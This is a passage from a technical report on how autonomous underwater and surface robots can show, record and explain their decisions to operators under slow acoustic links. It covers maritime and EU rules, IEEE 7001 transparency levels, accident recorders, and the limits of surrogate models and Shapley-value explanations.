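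Under the code, software should be transparent and explainable "for all decision-making processes". The stated purpose is narrower: relevant personnel should have an appropriate understanding of the technology, how its makers developed it and how it operates, with documentation that others can audit. A company could plausibly achieve that purpose with a good manual and a training course.

Under the IMO code's chapter on alerts, an alert should help the operator understand the consequences of a situation and decide what to do. After an audible alert, the display should give at least the cause on request. The code does not give the operator an equally clear right to know why the ship turned.

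The provisions on human intervention are firmer. A human master should be responsible for the ship at all times but need not be on board. Overrides for automatic navigation should be simple, immediate and independent of the system they override, and the person taking over should have ample time to understand the situation.

### Safety regulators and classification societies

Classification societies are companies that write technical rules for ships and offshore structures and check compliance with them. One of the largest is the Norwegian society DNV. Its *IMO MSC 111* (2026) describes the new code as goal-based, meaning that the code sets aims and leaves the technical solution largely open. DNV also has its own class notations for autonomous and remotely operated ships, which record how much autonomy each function, such as navigation or engineering, has and whether control is on board or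 ashore.

Nuclear and offshore safety regulators mostly rely on general duties. In Britain, the company running a nuclear site or an oil platform must show that it has reduced risks as far as is reasonably practicable, and it must account for an inspection robot as it would any other equipment. If safety depends on an operator stopping the robot in time, the company should have to show that the operator can tell when to do so. This could be a stricter test than a clause about displays, depending on what the inspector asks. In 2024 the British, Canadian and American nuclear regulators jointly published principles for AI, which add guidance but no binding duty to explain.

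The table sets out the duties in the main texts, including IEEE 7001, a voluntary standard on transparency.

| Text | Show | Record | Explain | Allow intervention | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation (European Union) | Complete and accurate view; alerts | Safety-related decisions for one year, for authorities | Planned actions and why, for some self-evolving machines | Stop, start, move to safety | Applies from 20 January 2027 |
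| AI Act, Articles 12–14 (European Union) | Enough to interpret output | Automatic logs, generally for six months | Information that helps explain output, where applicable | Override and stop | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028; machinery version unwritten |
| MASS Code (IMO) | Accurate, timely information; state of the link | At least 30 days, including automated decisions | Explainable software; cause of alerts on request | Immediate override | Voluntary since 1 July 2026 |
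| IEEE 7001 | Depends on the chosen level | Depends on the chosen level | Answers on request from user level 3 | Outside its main subject | Voluntary |

### The levels of IEEE 7001

IEEE 7001, a standard from the engineering association IEEE, describes measurable, testable levels of transparency so that assessors can judge a system objectively, according to *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023). In the standard, "transparency" includes explanations. The information must be honest, relevant to the causes of the system's behaviour, and in a form that is meaningful to the recipient.

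The standard distinguishes five groups: users, the public and bystanders, safety certifiers, incident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. A robot gets a separate transparency level for each group, from 0 (none) to 5. The standard sets no general minimum, so a company or its customer chooses the target.

Alan Winfield, Helen Hastie of the ORCA Hub and the other drafters described the levels in a 2021 paper on the draft. The table paraphrases the levels for users and applies them to an AUV that rises unexpectedly during a pipeline survey.

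| User level | What the system must offer | What the AUV's operator would have |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Telemetry, with no help in interpreting it |
| 1 | Accessible documents on how it works and what it does in typical situations | A manual that lists the conditions that make the AUV surface |
| 2 | Interactive training material | A simulator in which to practise routine ascents and leaks |
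| 3 | A brief, immediate explanation of its latest action, on request | A button that returns "position error over limit, surfacing for satellite fix" |
| 4 | A brief, immediate answer about what it would do in a given situation, on request | An answer to "What will you do if the battery falls to 20%?" |
| 5 | A continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs and situation | A running account, shorter for an expert and fuller for a beginner |

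Reaching Level 3 makes the biggest difference for inspection work, because below it the operator has to use training and telemetry to work out why the robot acted as it did. Level 5 may not be the best target, because a continuous explanation could distract an operator watching three vehicles, and the acoustic link to an AUV may not be able to carry it.

Suppose a newly sold legged robot approaches a stairway on a fixed platform in Dutch waters in February 2027 and turns back. Under the Machinery Regulation, the operator should be able to see where the robot is and that it has turned. They can stop it or send it to a safe position, and should get an alert if the situation is dangerous and needs their intervention. The robot should also communicate its plan to turn back and the reason, where relevant, but only if its software is self-evolving rather than a fixed set of rules. A customer who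 had written IEEE user level 3 into the purchase contract could expect an answer, such as "hose on third step", with either kind of software. For now, a contract may be an operating company's most dependable way to get explanations.

### An investigator's case

Suppose a 24-metre USV turns across the path of a supply ship at night, the two collide, and an investigator has to find out why.

The IMO code would help this investigator if the flag state had applied it to so small a vessel. Under the code, ship and shore systems should keep enough data to restore a complete record of operations, including remote commands and automated decisions, and investigators should receive it on request. The minimum storage period of 30 days is long enough for a collision, which is noticed immediately, but could be too short if a USV's towed equipment damages a pipeline and nobody finds the damage until the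 next year's survey. The Machinery Regulation's one-year record would not help, because the regulation does not cover seagoing vessels.

IEEE 7001's levels for investigators cover recording, and the higher ones require more than a log of the system's inputs and outputs. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) and *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) both propose a robot equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder. The 2017 paper is about robots that reason about ethics, and suggests recording the sequence of internal states just before an accident so that an investigator can discover exactly why the robot made the wrong decision. The same idea would work for a USV with explicit rules, since the record could show which rule caused a turn. It would probably be less useful for a large neural network, whose internal states are mostly long lists of numbers that can't be interpreted without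 a further method.

The 2020 paper described plans for three mock accidents, involving an assisted-living robot, a toy or educational robot and an autonomous vehicle, with people playing the victims, witnesses and investigators. It argued that each field needs its own recorder standard. A maritime standard would have to cover the control room as well as the vessel.

### Meeting the rules with a display nobody understands

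A manufacturer could satisfy much of this with a screen that operators cannot understand. The Machinery Regulation's clause on supervisory functions requires a "complete and accurate view" but does not mention comprehensibility, so forty live readings in small type might well comply. The ergonomic clause on planned actions requires a comprehensible message but does not expressly require the stated reason to be the true one, so a robot could give a simple, plausible and wrong reason and still appear to comply.

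The AI Act is better worded, because Article 14 is about what people can do, such as interpret the output and notice anomalies. Its effect will depend heavily on the technical standards that turn this into tests. If an assessor only checks that the instructions contain the right headings, a long manual will pass even if it doesn't help operators do these things. IEEE 7001 carries a similar risk at level 3. An assessor can easily confirm that a button produces a short explanation within a second, but would need an experiment with operators to find out whether the explanation means anything to them on a night shift.

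Regulators have some reason to avoid a fixed comprehension test. Results would vary with training, language and fatigue, and a company might design its display for the test instead of the job. The IMO code's reasonable compromise is that remote operators should take an active part in validating the system in realistic scenarios before it is certified. A surveyor at such a trial could watch an operator fail to find the reason for a change of course. But the code sets no pass mark for understanding, so the surveyor would have to decide whether that failure was serious enough to withhold the certificate.

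## What reaches the operator over a slow or broken link

A remote operator can see only what the link has delivered, however well designed the display is. While an AUV is under water, that may be a few dozen characters at a time.

Some information is lost at each step between an AUV's sensors and the operator's screen. If the AUV starts to rise halfway along a pipeline, for example, data about the ascent go from the sensors to the software, then into a log, then into a message and finally onto the screen.

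The software first reduces the sensor readings to an internal state. A sonar picture might become "obstacle 12 metres ahead", without the shape from which an engineer would have recognised a fishing net. The software then writes part of that state to the log. If it records the switch to "go to surface" but not the alternatives it rejected, nobody can use the log to find out why it rejected them. Only a small part of the log goes into messages, some of which arrive late or never. The screen may then round the values or leave out the time of each reading.

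The step from log to message probably loses the most information. *General Anomaly Detection of Underwater Gliders Validated by Large-scale Deployment Datasets* (Yang, Lembke and colleagues, 2023) gives figures for gliders, which are slow AUVs that move by changing their buoyancy and can stay at sea for months. A glider logs about 3,000 variables roughly once a second. It surfaces about every four hours and sends a file that may hold fewer than 30 variables, sampled every 18 to 1,800 seconds, often from only every third or fourth dive. On those figures, even a file sampled every 18 seconds carries less than one in 1,800 of the logged values.

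### What each link can carry

Radio waves barely penetrate seawater, so AUVs send most messages as sound. Sound travels through water at about 1,500 metres per second, according to *Underwater Optical Wireless Communications, Networking, and Localization* (2018), so a message takes two seconds to cover three kilometres. *State-of-the-Art Underwater Vehicles and Technologies Enabling Smart Ocean* (2024) reports that the low frequencies that travel farthest carry only tens to hundreds of bits per second. High frequencies can carry hundreds of kilobits per second, but only over a few hundred metres.

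*The WHOI Micro-Modem* (Freitag, Grund and colleagues, 2005) describes a modem from the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution that sends 80 bits per second by default and reached two to four kilometres in shallow water. At that rate, a 60-character message of 480 bits takes 6 seconds, and a 200-kilobyte image takes about 5.6 hours. The real times are a little longer because the modem sends a short introductory packet before each transfer, and the default packet holds only 32 bytes, so the message needs two.

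The table applies the same calculation to other links, including a small AUV modem (*Micron Modem datasheet*, 2025), the modem used in *A Natural Language Interface with Relayed Acoustic Communications* (Robb, Scharff Willners and colleagues, 2018), and the Iridium satellite service described in *Communication Framework for AUVs in Coastal Observatories* (Pereira, 2009). The radio figures come from *System for multi-robotic exploration of underground environments* (2021), and the Perseverance rover figures come from NASA's *Rover Components*. The times do not include the effects of errors, packet overhead or propagation delay.

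| Link | Bits per second | 60-character message | 200-kilobyte image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small AUV modem | 40 | 12 seconds | 11 hours |
| Micro-Modem, default mode | 80 | 6 seconds | 5.6 hours |
| Micro-Modem, fastest mode | 5,000 | 0.1 seconds | 5 minutes |
| Modem in the 2018 sea trial | 13,900 | 0.03 seconds | 2 minutes |
| Iridium satellite call | 2,400 | 0.2 seconds | 11 minutes |
| Radio relays dropped in tunnels | 432 | 1 second | 1 hour |
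| Mid-range radio in tunnels | 1,000,000 | Almost instant | 1.6 seconds |
| Perseverance straight to Earth, slowest listed rate | 160 | 3 seconds | 2.8 hours |
| Perseverance to an orbiter | 2,000,000 | Almost instant | 0.8 seconds |

These are maximum or nominal rates, except for the rover's direct link, and real links also drop out. The Micro-Modem withholds damaged packets and reports an error, which prevents false readings but makes the operator wait for another attempt. Freitag and colleagues add that a data transmission generally masks the sound signals the vehicle uses to navigate, so sending a long explanation could make the vehicle's position less certain.

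A satellite link is faster, but the AUV has to surface to use it. Pereira warns that slow transfers keep a vehicle at the surface for longer, which is dangerous in heavy ship traffic. Newer equipment helps. In *high bandwidth open seas*, Liquid Robotics advertises 464 kilobits per second for its Wave Glider, a surface vehicle. Connections still fail, though. Yahnker, Bozzone and colleagues (2012) reported that the Seaglider, an underwater glider, connected on the first call almost 90% of the time after engineers had improved it.

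Steel and concrete also block radio, though less completely than water does. *Lessons from the Field* (Lichtenfeld, Bark and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that opened a valve in a German chemical plant after a fire in late 2024, while its operators stayed more than 200 metres away because of the explosion risk. Steel-reinforced brick walls weakened the signal so much that drone pilots had to abort an indoor flight meant to give the operators a second view. The team had also removed the robot's laser scanner, thermal cameras and assistance software, partly because these needed Wi-Fi. The operators had three video feeds and a diagram of the robot's joints. They were steering the robot directly, so it had no decisions to explain, but an autonomous robot on the same link would have had little bandwidth for explaining its decisions.

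Relays can help maintain a connection. In an indoor test in *A Directional Antenna based Leader-Follower Relay System for End-to-End Robot Communications* (2017), the connection weakened and eventually failed as the user turned corners, but it stayed stable with two relay robots. The underground team had 1 megabit per second for all its robots over about 300 metres, which was enough for poor video, basic maps and pictures of detected objects. The operator could call a robot back from beyond that range through relays that the robots had dropped.

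Mars rovers send far more data than AUVs, but it takes longer to arrive. A signal takes between 3 and 22.4 minutes to reach Earth, and the rovers have no line of sight to Earth for about 12 hours a day, according to NASA's *Mars Relay Network*. Yet orbiters relayed about 3.2 gigabits a day from the two rovers between February and May 2026, even after the loss of the MAVEN orbiter. An AUV transmitting continuously at 80 bits per second would send about 7 megabits a day. The rover team can therefore study a rover's decision in detail the next day, whereas an AUV operator may get one line of text within seconds and nothing more until the vehicle surfaces.

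### Old reasons and rival causes

An explanation can become false while it is still on the operator's screen. Suppose the AUV starts to rise at 14:02 because its position error has passed the limit, and it sends that reason. At 14:04 its leak sensor detects water, but noise destroys the message reporting the leak, and the next one doesn't go out until 14:07. For those three minutes, the operator sees "surfacing for satellite fix" and has no reason to call a recovery crew.

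Sparse data can also fit several causes. In October 2022 a glider called Franklin aborted twice and later surfaced up to 40 minutes late. Its pilots suspected that remoras, fish that cling to larger animals, had attached to it or that something was obstructing its port wing. Yang and colleagues write that pilots can never conclusively confirm such guesses during the mission.

Sometimes a problem with the vehicle also degrades the link. *Anomaly Detection of Underwater Gliders Verified by Deployment Data* (Yang, Hou and colleagues, 2022) describes a glider, Angus, that flew slowly and lost its satellite connection several times at each surfacing. Remoras attached to the glider were the likely cause, because their weight can keep the antenna partly under water. Operators should therefore treat a worsening link as a possible sign of a problem with the vehicle.

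The same paper describes a case that engineers could settle only after recovering the glider. Stella came back in July 2021 with one wing missing and a shark's tooth in its hull. Engineers then found in its full log a sudden roll at a depth of about 55 metres, 12 days before the recovery. Another glider's log recorded a violent roll and pitch that lasted about four minutes. An event that short could easily fall between two transmitted samples half an hour apart, although this glider also kept a smaller tilt afterwards.

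Software can get more out of the sparse data. The researchers' program estimates a glider's speed through the water from its track and heading, and flags an anomaly when that speed is outside the normal range. It treats the anomaly as a false alarm if its estimate of the ocean current differs too much from the glider's own. For the glider USF-Sam, the program detected a problem at about 20:00 on 11 March 2023 using the full log, and about seven hours later, at about 03:00, using only the data that had reached shore. The researchers ran both tests after the event, and the program only flagged an anomaly, so an operator couldn't tell from the flag whether a remora had attached itself to the glider or the glider had lost a wing.

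### Explaining on board or ashore

A system can work out the reason on the vehicle and send the result, or send data about the vehicle's state and work out the reason ashore.

The software on board has the readings that triggered the decision and can explain it in a very short message. One byte could identify any of 256 reasons, two could hold the measured value, two more the limit, and four the time. The resulting 72 bits would take less than a second to send at 80 bits per second. A program ashore could turn them into "14:02, position error 31 metres, limit 30, surfacing for satellite fix". By contrast, sending one second of a log with 3,000 four-byte variables would take 20 minutes at the same rate.

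The drawback is that engineers must decide in advance which reasons the vehicle can report. Each follow-up question also requires a message in each direction. If the vehicle's model of its own state is wrong, for example because it failed to detect a dropped weight, its explanation will contain the same error.

A program ashore has more computing power and can use other information, such as the weather or a report from a nearby ship. It can also answer many questions about the same data without using the link, but it has to fill gaps in that data with assumptions.

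Robb and colleagues tested a system of this second kind at sea, using MIRIAM, the ORCA Hub's chat system. An AUV surveyed the seabed of a Scottish sea loch and sent data by sound to a small surface vessel, which relayed the data by Wi-Fi. In the control room, MIRIAM regularly copied the latest mission data from the vehicle-control software into a database and used that database to answer questions. An operator could therefore get an immediate answer based on old data.

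The team had developed MIRIAM with a simulator in which vehicles were always available over Wi-Fi, so in the trial its software for finding vehicles did not work properly when a real one was only intermittently available. Differences in message format also affected the AUV's reported position. The six days of trials showed that the whole chain could work, but did not measure whether the answers were correct or useful.

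Spacecraft engineers have gone further in working out reasons from incomplete data. In *Operations for Autonomous Spacecraft*, Castano, Vaquero and colleagues (2021) planned an imaginary mission to Neptune and its moon Triton. The spacecraft could not send home every image its software had analysed, or everything its planner had considered each time it changed the plan. If it reported no plume of gas on Triton, there might be no plume, the detector's threshold might be too high, or the camera might have the wrong settings.

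Castano and colleagues' method combines the data received with models of the spacecraft, its surroundings and its decision software. It works out what each hypothesis would imply and selects the one with the smallest total error between the models and the data. An AUV company could use the same approach to judge whether a leak or a faulty leak sensor better explains its data. However, the answer depends on the models, and Castano and colleagues say that planners based on rules of thumb are hard to model this way. Six people, two of them from the project team, tried mock-ups of the displays and reacted fairly well. The displays did not yet include the inferred causes, so the study can't show whether operators would have identified the right one.

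For inspection AUVs, it seems best for the vehicle to send a compact reason with the readings behind it, and for a program ashore to check that reason against everything else that is known. MIRIAM can label possible reasons with a confidence level, which would help when the check leaves more than one possible reason. If the result of the check conflicts with the vehicle's reason, the operator should see both.

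### Choosing what to send

A vehicle can use much less bandwidth by sending only unexpected information. *Compressed Underwater Acoustic Communications for Dynamic Interaction with Underwater Vehicles* (2019) describes a scheme in which the vehicle and the control centre each predict what the other will do and stay silent while the predictions hold. This suits explanation well because operators mostly ask about unexpected events. But silence could also mean that the modem has failed, so the vehicle still needs to send a short "all normal" signal at fixed times.

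A robot can also send conclusions instead of raw data. In mine-hunting trials in 2005, an AUV analysed its sonar images with three programs and sent the operator each object's location and three scores from 0 to 100. The scores took up very little space, but the operator could not see the object itself. Some researchers now use language models to choose the most important content in an image, as in *Semantic Communication based on Large Language Model for Underwater Image Transmission* (2024). *Semantic Communication for the Internet of Underwater Things* (2026) warns that a mission may fail if such a system misclassifies an obstacle or leaves out a relevant observation. It recommends keeping the raw data on board and letting users request more when confidence is low.

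Compression that invents detail is probably the riskiest kind for inspection. *AquaScope* (2025), a system for sending pictures between divers' mobile devices, uses a generative model to fill in parts of an image lost in transmission. *Cross-Modal Semantic Successive Refinement for Generative Image Communication over Underwater Acoustic Channels* (2026) also rebuilds images with a generative model. A plausible reconstruction is fine for casual pictures, but in a weld inspection the model could erase a crack or draw one that isn't there. The display should therefore mark every generated area, and no one should accept or reject a weld on that image alone.

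### Showing age and gaps

Some interfaces already show the state of the link, including one for ground robots presented in *A New UGV Teleoperation Interface for Improved Awareness of Network Connectivity* (2017). *Few common failure cases in mobile robots* (2015), which draws on frequent disconnections in CERN's tunnels, recommends warning operators before a robot loses its link or runs out of energy. Much less work seems to have been published on labelling individual readings, or the explanations based on them, with their age.

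Each reading should include the time the vehicle took it, because a newly arrived message may contain old data. An explanation should include the time of its oldest important input. A chart should leave a visible gap where data are missing instead of joining the points on either side, and "no leak reported" should look different from "no leak data since 14:02".

The map needs similar treatment. An AUV travelling at 2.5 knots can be almost 400 metres from its last reported position after five minutes. A circle that grows with time would show this better than a fixed dot. The only extra data all of this requires from the vehicle is a time stamp. However, too many warnings about old data could clutter the screen, and operators might learn to ignore them.

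### Recorders for the questions that have to wait

When the link can't carry enough data to establish the cause of an event, the vehicle has to store the evidence until someone recovers it. In *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022) drafted an open standard for a recorder that securely stores a robot's sensor data, actuator data and control decisions. The standard is meant for robots that deal with people, but an AUV needs to record the same three kinds of data.

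Storage is limited, so recorders overwrite their oldest data. *Robot Accident Investigation* says that an aircraft recorder typically keeps 17 to 25 hours and a car's may keep as little as 30 seconds. The AUV in the Scottish trial could run for 8 to 14 hours, so a recorder that kept as much as an aircraft's would cover its whole mission. If a glider with the same recorder struck something in its first week, it would overwrite the evidence long before recovery. Robots need not overwrite ordinary telemetry, because a log of 3,000 four-byte values a second adds up to about one gigabyte a day, which fits easily on a modern memory card. Video and raw sonar take far more space, so engineers could keep these only for the minutes around each alarm or change of behaviour. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* leaves open which data a recorder needs, how often it should store them and for how long.

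Recorded data still need interpretation. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes an accident staged with volunteers, in which investigators used witness interviews alongside the robot's recorded data. An accident 80 metres under water is unlikely to have witnesses, so an AUV investigation would depend more heavily on the recorder and the control-room log, which would need synchronised clocks.

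A recorder also has to be on the robot when something goes wrong. In the German chemical plant, the team had removed its sensor box and was left with a low-quality dashboard camera. Lichtenfeld and colleagues suggest building cheap, disposable sensor modules that could record a mission even when they can't transmit. If an AUV never comes back, the recorder inside its hull is lost too, and the few messages that reached shore may be the only evidence of what happened.

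## Working out why the robot acted: expert models and learned stand-ins

Even when the link works, an AUV mostly sends depths, positions and the name of its current objective, so a program still has to work out the reason for its actions. The program can use an expert's account of how the vehicle decides, or a surrogate model, which is a simpler model trained to imitate the autonomy software. If the autonomy software uses explicit rules or goals, the program may be able to read the reason directly from it. Any of these methods could show the operator "surfacing for a satellite fix", but some would give the operator better grounds for believing it than others.

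### An expert's account in MIRIAM

MIRIAM, the ORCA Hub's chat system, relies on an expert's knowledge. In *Explain Yourself*, Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues (2018) describe how the expert watched videos of missions on SeeTrack, SeeByte's control-room display, and said aloud why the vehicle was doing each thing. The researchers turned this commentary into a decision tree. An event such as "spiralling up" has general reasons below it, such as taking a GPS fix or moving to a safe depth, and more specific reasons below those, such as taking the fix at the start of a survey to improve the data.

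When an operator types a question, MIRIAM goes through four steps:

1. A set of language rules identifies the question and the vehicle. The rules can also handle follow-ups such as "What about vehicle1?"
2. The program checks the tree against the mission's current status and history to find the possible reasons.
3. It gives each possible reason a confidence value, which depends on the information available at that point.
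4. It puts the reasons into fixed sentences and labels each one as high confidence (above 80%), medium (40% to 80%) or low (below 40%). The researchers chose these limits with the expert.

In one example, an operator sees an AUV spiralling up and asks why. The data fit two reasons, so MIRIAM lists both with medium confidence: the vehicle is taking a GPS fix, or it is moving to its safe depth of 5 metres. The operator asks again a little later. The vehicle's reason for rising has not changed, but MIRIAM now has more data and gives only the GPS fix, with high confidence.

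In another example, the operator notices that the AUV has not taken a GPS fix for some time and asks why. MIRIAM replies, with high confidence, that the vehicle is not allowed to take fixes during its transit to the next point. Telemetry would be unlikely to reveal this, because no event is recorded when a fix is not taken. MIRIAM can answer only because the expert also described what the vehicle is not allowed to do.

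The fixed sentences were a deliberate choice. Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable Autonomy*, report that customers in the military and the energy industry preferred them to the varied wording of statistical methods. MIRIAM can also give a single reason instead of a list, choosing the one with the highest confidence and breaking ties using an order the expert recommended. The drawback is that a later answer may replace that reason with a completely different one, which can look as if the system has changed its mind.

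This method works with any kind of autonomy software, since the expert only has to watch the vehicle and know how it operates. The expert can also come from the same group as the operators, so the reasons are likely to be in terms the operators already use. But the tree records the expert's beliefs about the software, so if the expert is wrong about when the vehicle takes a fix, MIRIAM will repeat the mistake, possibly with high confidence. A label of "high" means that the reason fits the tree and the mission data well, not that such reasons have been right more than 80% of the time. The researchers' 2018 test of explanation styles measured people's reactions and did not compare MIRIAM's reasons with the vehicle's own records. The tree may also have no branch for events the videos didn't show, such as a leak.

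### Learning the tree from data

In 2022, Gavriilidis and colleagues tried to learn the tree from the vehicle's data instead. They used knowledge distillation, which trains a small, readable model to reproduce the choices of a more complicated system. Their program recorded the vehicle's state, including its battery, location, speed, exclusion zones and objectives, along with the behaviour active at the time. A learning algorithm then looked for simple tests on the state that predict the behaviour. Each test became a fork in the tree, and each end point was a behaviour such as transit, survey, GPS fix or avoid obstacles.

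To explain a decision, the program finds the path through the tree that best matches the vehicle's current data. Suppose a vehicle is heading for its first waypoint when it detects an obstacle. The path now passes through the test "Was an obstacle found?" and ends at obstacle avoidance. The program reduces the path to a short record of the behaviour, the cause and the time, such as "obstacle avoidance, obstacle found, 14:02". A language-generation program then turns the record into a sentence.

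Gavriilidis and colleagues planned to run the whole system ashore, using whatever data the vehicles sent. They had tested it only in simulation, with SeeByte's Neptune software steering around a field of obstacles. They reported that the tree captured the main changes in behaviour but gave no accuracy figure.

The follow-up, *A Surrogate Model Framework for Explainable Autonomous Behaviour*, does give figures. It uses five features of the vehicle's state to predict which of six behaviours is active: wait, transit, survey, hold position, replanned transit or avoid obstacle. The features are whether a plan is ready, the current objective, the type of progress being made, whether the objective has changed, and whether the vehicle has found an obstacle.

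The researchers simulated 10 missions with an average length of 22.5 minutes and collected 5,056 records, or about one every 2.7 seconds. They trained five kinds of model on these records and chose the decision tree because people can read it. The tree predicted the behaviour correctly 89.8% of the time, compared with 89.9% for a small neural network and 66.6% for the weakest model.

After the surrogate predicts a behaviour, the system calculates how much each feature contributed to the prediction and takes the cause from the most important ones. It stores the vessel, behaviour, cause and time, then uses grammar rules to turn them into a sentence.

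The team then tested the surrogate on data from two USVs on the Charles River in Boston. One vessel carried out the mission while the other looked for obstacles and reported them. The surrogate was right on 99% of 1,331 records. Surprisingly, it did better than in the simulations that produced its training data, probably because the river test was easier. The vessels never used the hold position behaviour, which had caused some of the errors in simulation.

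The remaining errors, about 13 records, were all confusions between survey and transit. The researchers suspect that the features did not fully capture the switch between the two. The errors are few, but operators are probably more likely to ask for a reason when the behaviour changes than halfway along a survey line, so a score that counted only the records around each change would be more informative.

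### Shapley values

The 2023 system measures each feature's importance with Shapley values, which were designed in game theory to divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the features, and the winnings are the difference between the model's usual output and its current output.

Suppose the surrogate gives a 0.2 chance of "avoid obstacle" without information on either of two features. The chance is 0.8 given only that there is an obstacle, 0.3 given only the state of the plan, and 0.9 given both. A feature's contribution is the average change it makes to the chance when the features are added in every possible order.

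| Order | Added by the obstacle | Added by the plan state |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle first | 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 | 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 |
| Plan state first | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 | 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The two contributions add up to 0.7, which is the rise from 0.2 to 0.9. The system would report the obstacle as the main cause.

The order makes no difference in this example, but it often does. If the obstacle alone had raised the chance only to 0.4, it would have added 0.2 when it came first and 0.6 when it came second. Its Shapley value would then be 0.4, and the plan state's would be 0.3.

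For any number of features, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr)$$

where $N$ is the set of all features, $S$ is a set of features that does not include $i$, and $v(S)$ is the model's output when it knows only the features in $S$. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. Five features have only 32 possible combinations, so a computer can work out the values exactly. With many features this takes too long, and programs estimate them.

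SHAP, the most common program for this job, interprets "knowing only" some features as fixing them at their present values and averaging the model's output over the possible values of the others. The 0.2 in the example is therefore an average over many situations. If engineers added a hundred missions in crowded water to the data, that average would probably rise and the obstacle's contribution would fall, even though neither the vehicle nor the obstacle had changed.

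Shapley values can also be misleading even when calculated exactly. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example with two features, each either 0 or 1. The table shows the model's output.

| | Feature B = 0 | Feature B = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Feature A = 0 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Feature A = 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose both features are 1, so the output is 1. Feature A alone guarantees this output, whatever the value of B. Yet A gets a Shapley value of zero, because learning A before B raises the average output from 0.75 to 1, while learning it after B lowers the average from 1.25 to 1, and the two changes cancel out. Feature B gets 0.25, so an operator who saw these scores would wrongly attribute the output to B.

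*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) presents a decision tree in which an irrelevant feature gets the largest score. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020), Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues had already argued that fixing the mathematical problems introduces further complications, such as the need for causal reasoning.

The researchers built these small trees to prove that such errors are possible, so we can't infer from them how often a robot's surrogate would make such errors. But Shapley values are hardly necessary for a small tree. The 2023 tree had at most 15 end points, and a program could search it for the smallest set of feature values that guarantees the prediction. Létoffé and colleagues describe this kind of explanation, which in their example is just "A = 1".

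### The false explanation

The 2023 paper examines four moments in one simulated mission, and the explanation at the third is false. The survey had already started, but the progress feature still had a value that led the surrogate to predict a different behaviour, apparently transit, so the system explained something the vessel was not doing.

The researchers attribute errors like this to an internal state of the autonomy software that is probably missing from their five features. Suppose 100 records have identical values for all five features, and the vessel was in transit in 90 of them and surveying in the other 10. The surrogate cannot tell these records apart, so the best it can do is predict transit for all 100 and be wrong about 10.

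The accuracy figures fit this explanation. A neural network can represent much more complicated patterns than a small tree, yet it was less than a tenth of a percentage point more accurate, which suggests that the features limited accuracy, rather than the choice of model. The researchers say more training data could improve accuracy, but finding the missing state seems more promising to me than collecting more records without it.

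A second kind of error has a similar cause. Sometimes the vessel found an obstacle and started to replan, but still carried on with its objective. The surrogate did not capture this and confused surveying, holding position and avoiding an obstacle. An operator who read that the vessel had been avoiding an obstacle might throw away good survey data.

The two methods also gave different causes for the same action. At the third moment, the tree used the progress type, the current objective and whether the objective was the same, while SHAP identified only the current objective. An engineer who relied on SHAP would have missed the progress feature, which led to the mistake. At the fourth moment, the tree identified a survey from its distinctive progress type, while SHAP also included both objective features. The researchers thought these additions were reasonable, but the reason given to the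 operator could still depend on which method the developer chose.

If the vehicle sends the name of its active behaviour, an interface could catch many false predictions by comparing that name with the surrogate's prediction. When the two differ, the interface should withhold the explanation and show only the behaviour.

### The right behaviour for the wrong reason

That check can't detect a surrogate that predicts the right behaviour for the wrong reason. Suppose an AUV is programmed to surface when its position error passes 30 metres, which in calm water happens about 20 minutes after the last fix. An engineer trains a surrogate on calm missions, using the time since the last fix as a feature but not the position error. The surrogate learns that the AUV surfaces after 20 minutes, and its predictions are almost perfect.

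Suppose the hull starts to leak 20 minutes after a position fix, and the AUV surfaces because of the leak. The surrogate also predicts that it will surface, so the accuracy score counts the prediction as correct. But the operator reads in the surrogate's explanation that the vehicle is taking a routine fix, and doesn't call a recovery crew.

Two surrogates could both score 100% on the same missions even if one used the timer and the other the position error, so more accuracy on those missions would not solve the problem. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) describes this as the Rashomon effect, in which models with similar accuracy can work differently inside and give different explanations for the same prediction. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) found a related weakness in surrogates of neural networks that predict numbers. Some matched the network closely but failed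 to reproduce what made it better than a simpler model.

A better test of faithfulness is whether the explanation helps someone predict what the system will do in a slightly different situation. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes this test for language models, but it would also suit an AUV simulator. An engineer who read "surfacing because 20 minutes have passed" would expect the vehicle to stay down 12 minutes after a fix, even in a strong current. If the simulated AUV surfaced then because its position error had already passed 30 metres, the explanation would have failed. The engineer could also test the explanation by adding a leak, a low battery or an obstacle, one at a time.

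Recent work on surrogates still relies heavily on imitation scores. *ReShap* (2026) studies software that learns by trial and error, and reports how often its surrogates choose the same action as the original. In two of its video games, one learned player used only one action in the recorded games. A surrogate that always chose that action would match the player perfectly without explaining its behaviour. *ORCAID* (2026) produces compact rules for continuous control, such as balancing a stick, and compares the surrogate's reward and actions with those of the original. These scores are useful to someone who wants to replace the original controller with a simpler one, but an operator who wants to understand the original's actions needs evidence of why it chose them.

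### Reading reasons from the software

When a robot's software chooses actions by explicit rules, a program can record which rules led to each action. *WHY* (2017) does this for a robot that navigates indoors. Some of the robot's rules are strict, such as not going within a set distance of an obstacle. Others express preferences, such as getting close to the target or turning away from nearby obstacles. When someone asks why the robot chose an action, the program answers with a fixed phrase for each rule that led to the choice.

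Other researchers use belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) describes such a robot as having beliefs about the world, goals, and a library of plans. When an event occurs, the software looks for a matching plan, and the plans it has adopted are its intentions. A belief here is a stored statement, such as "there is an obstacle ahead", that may be false.

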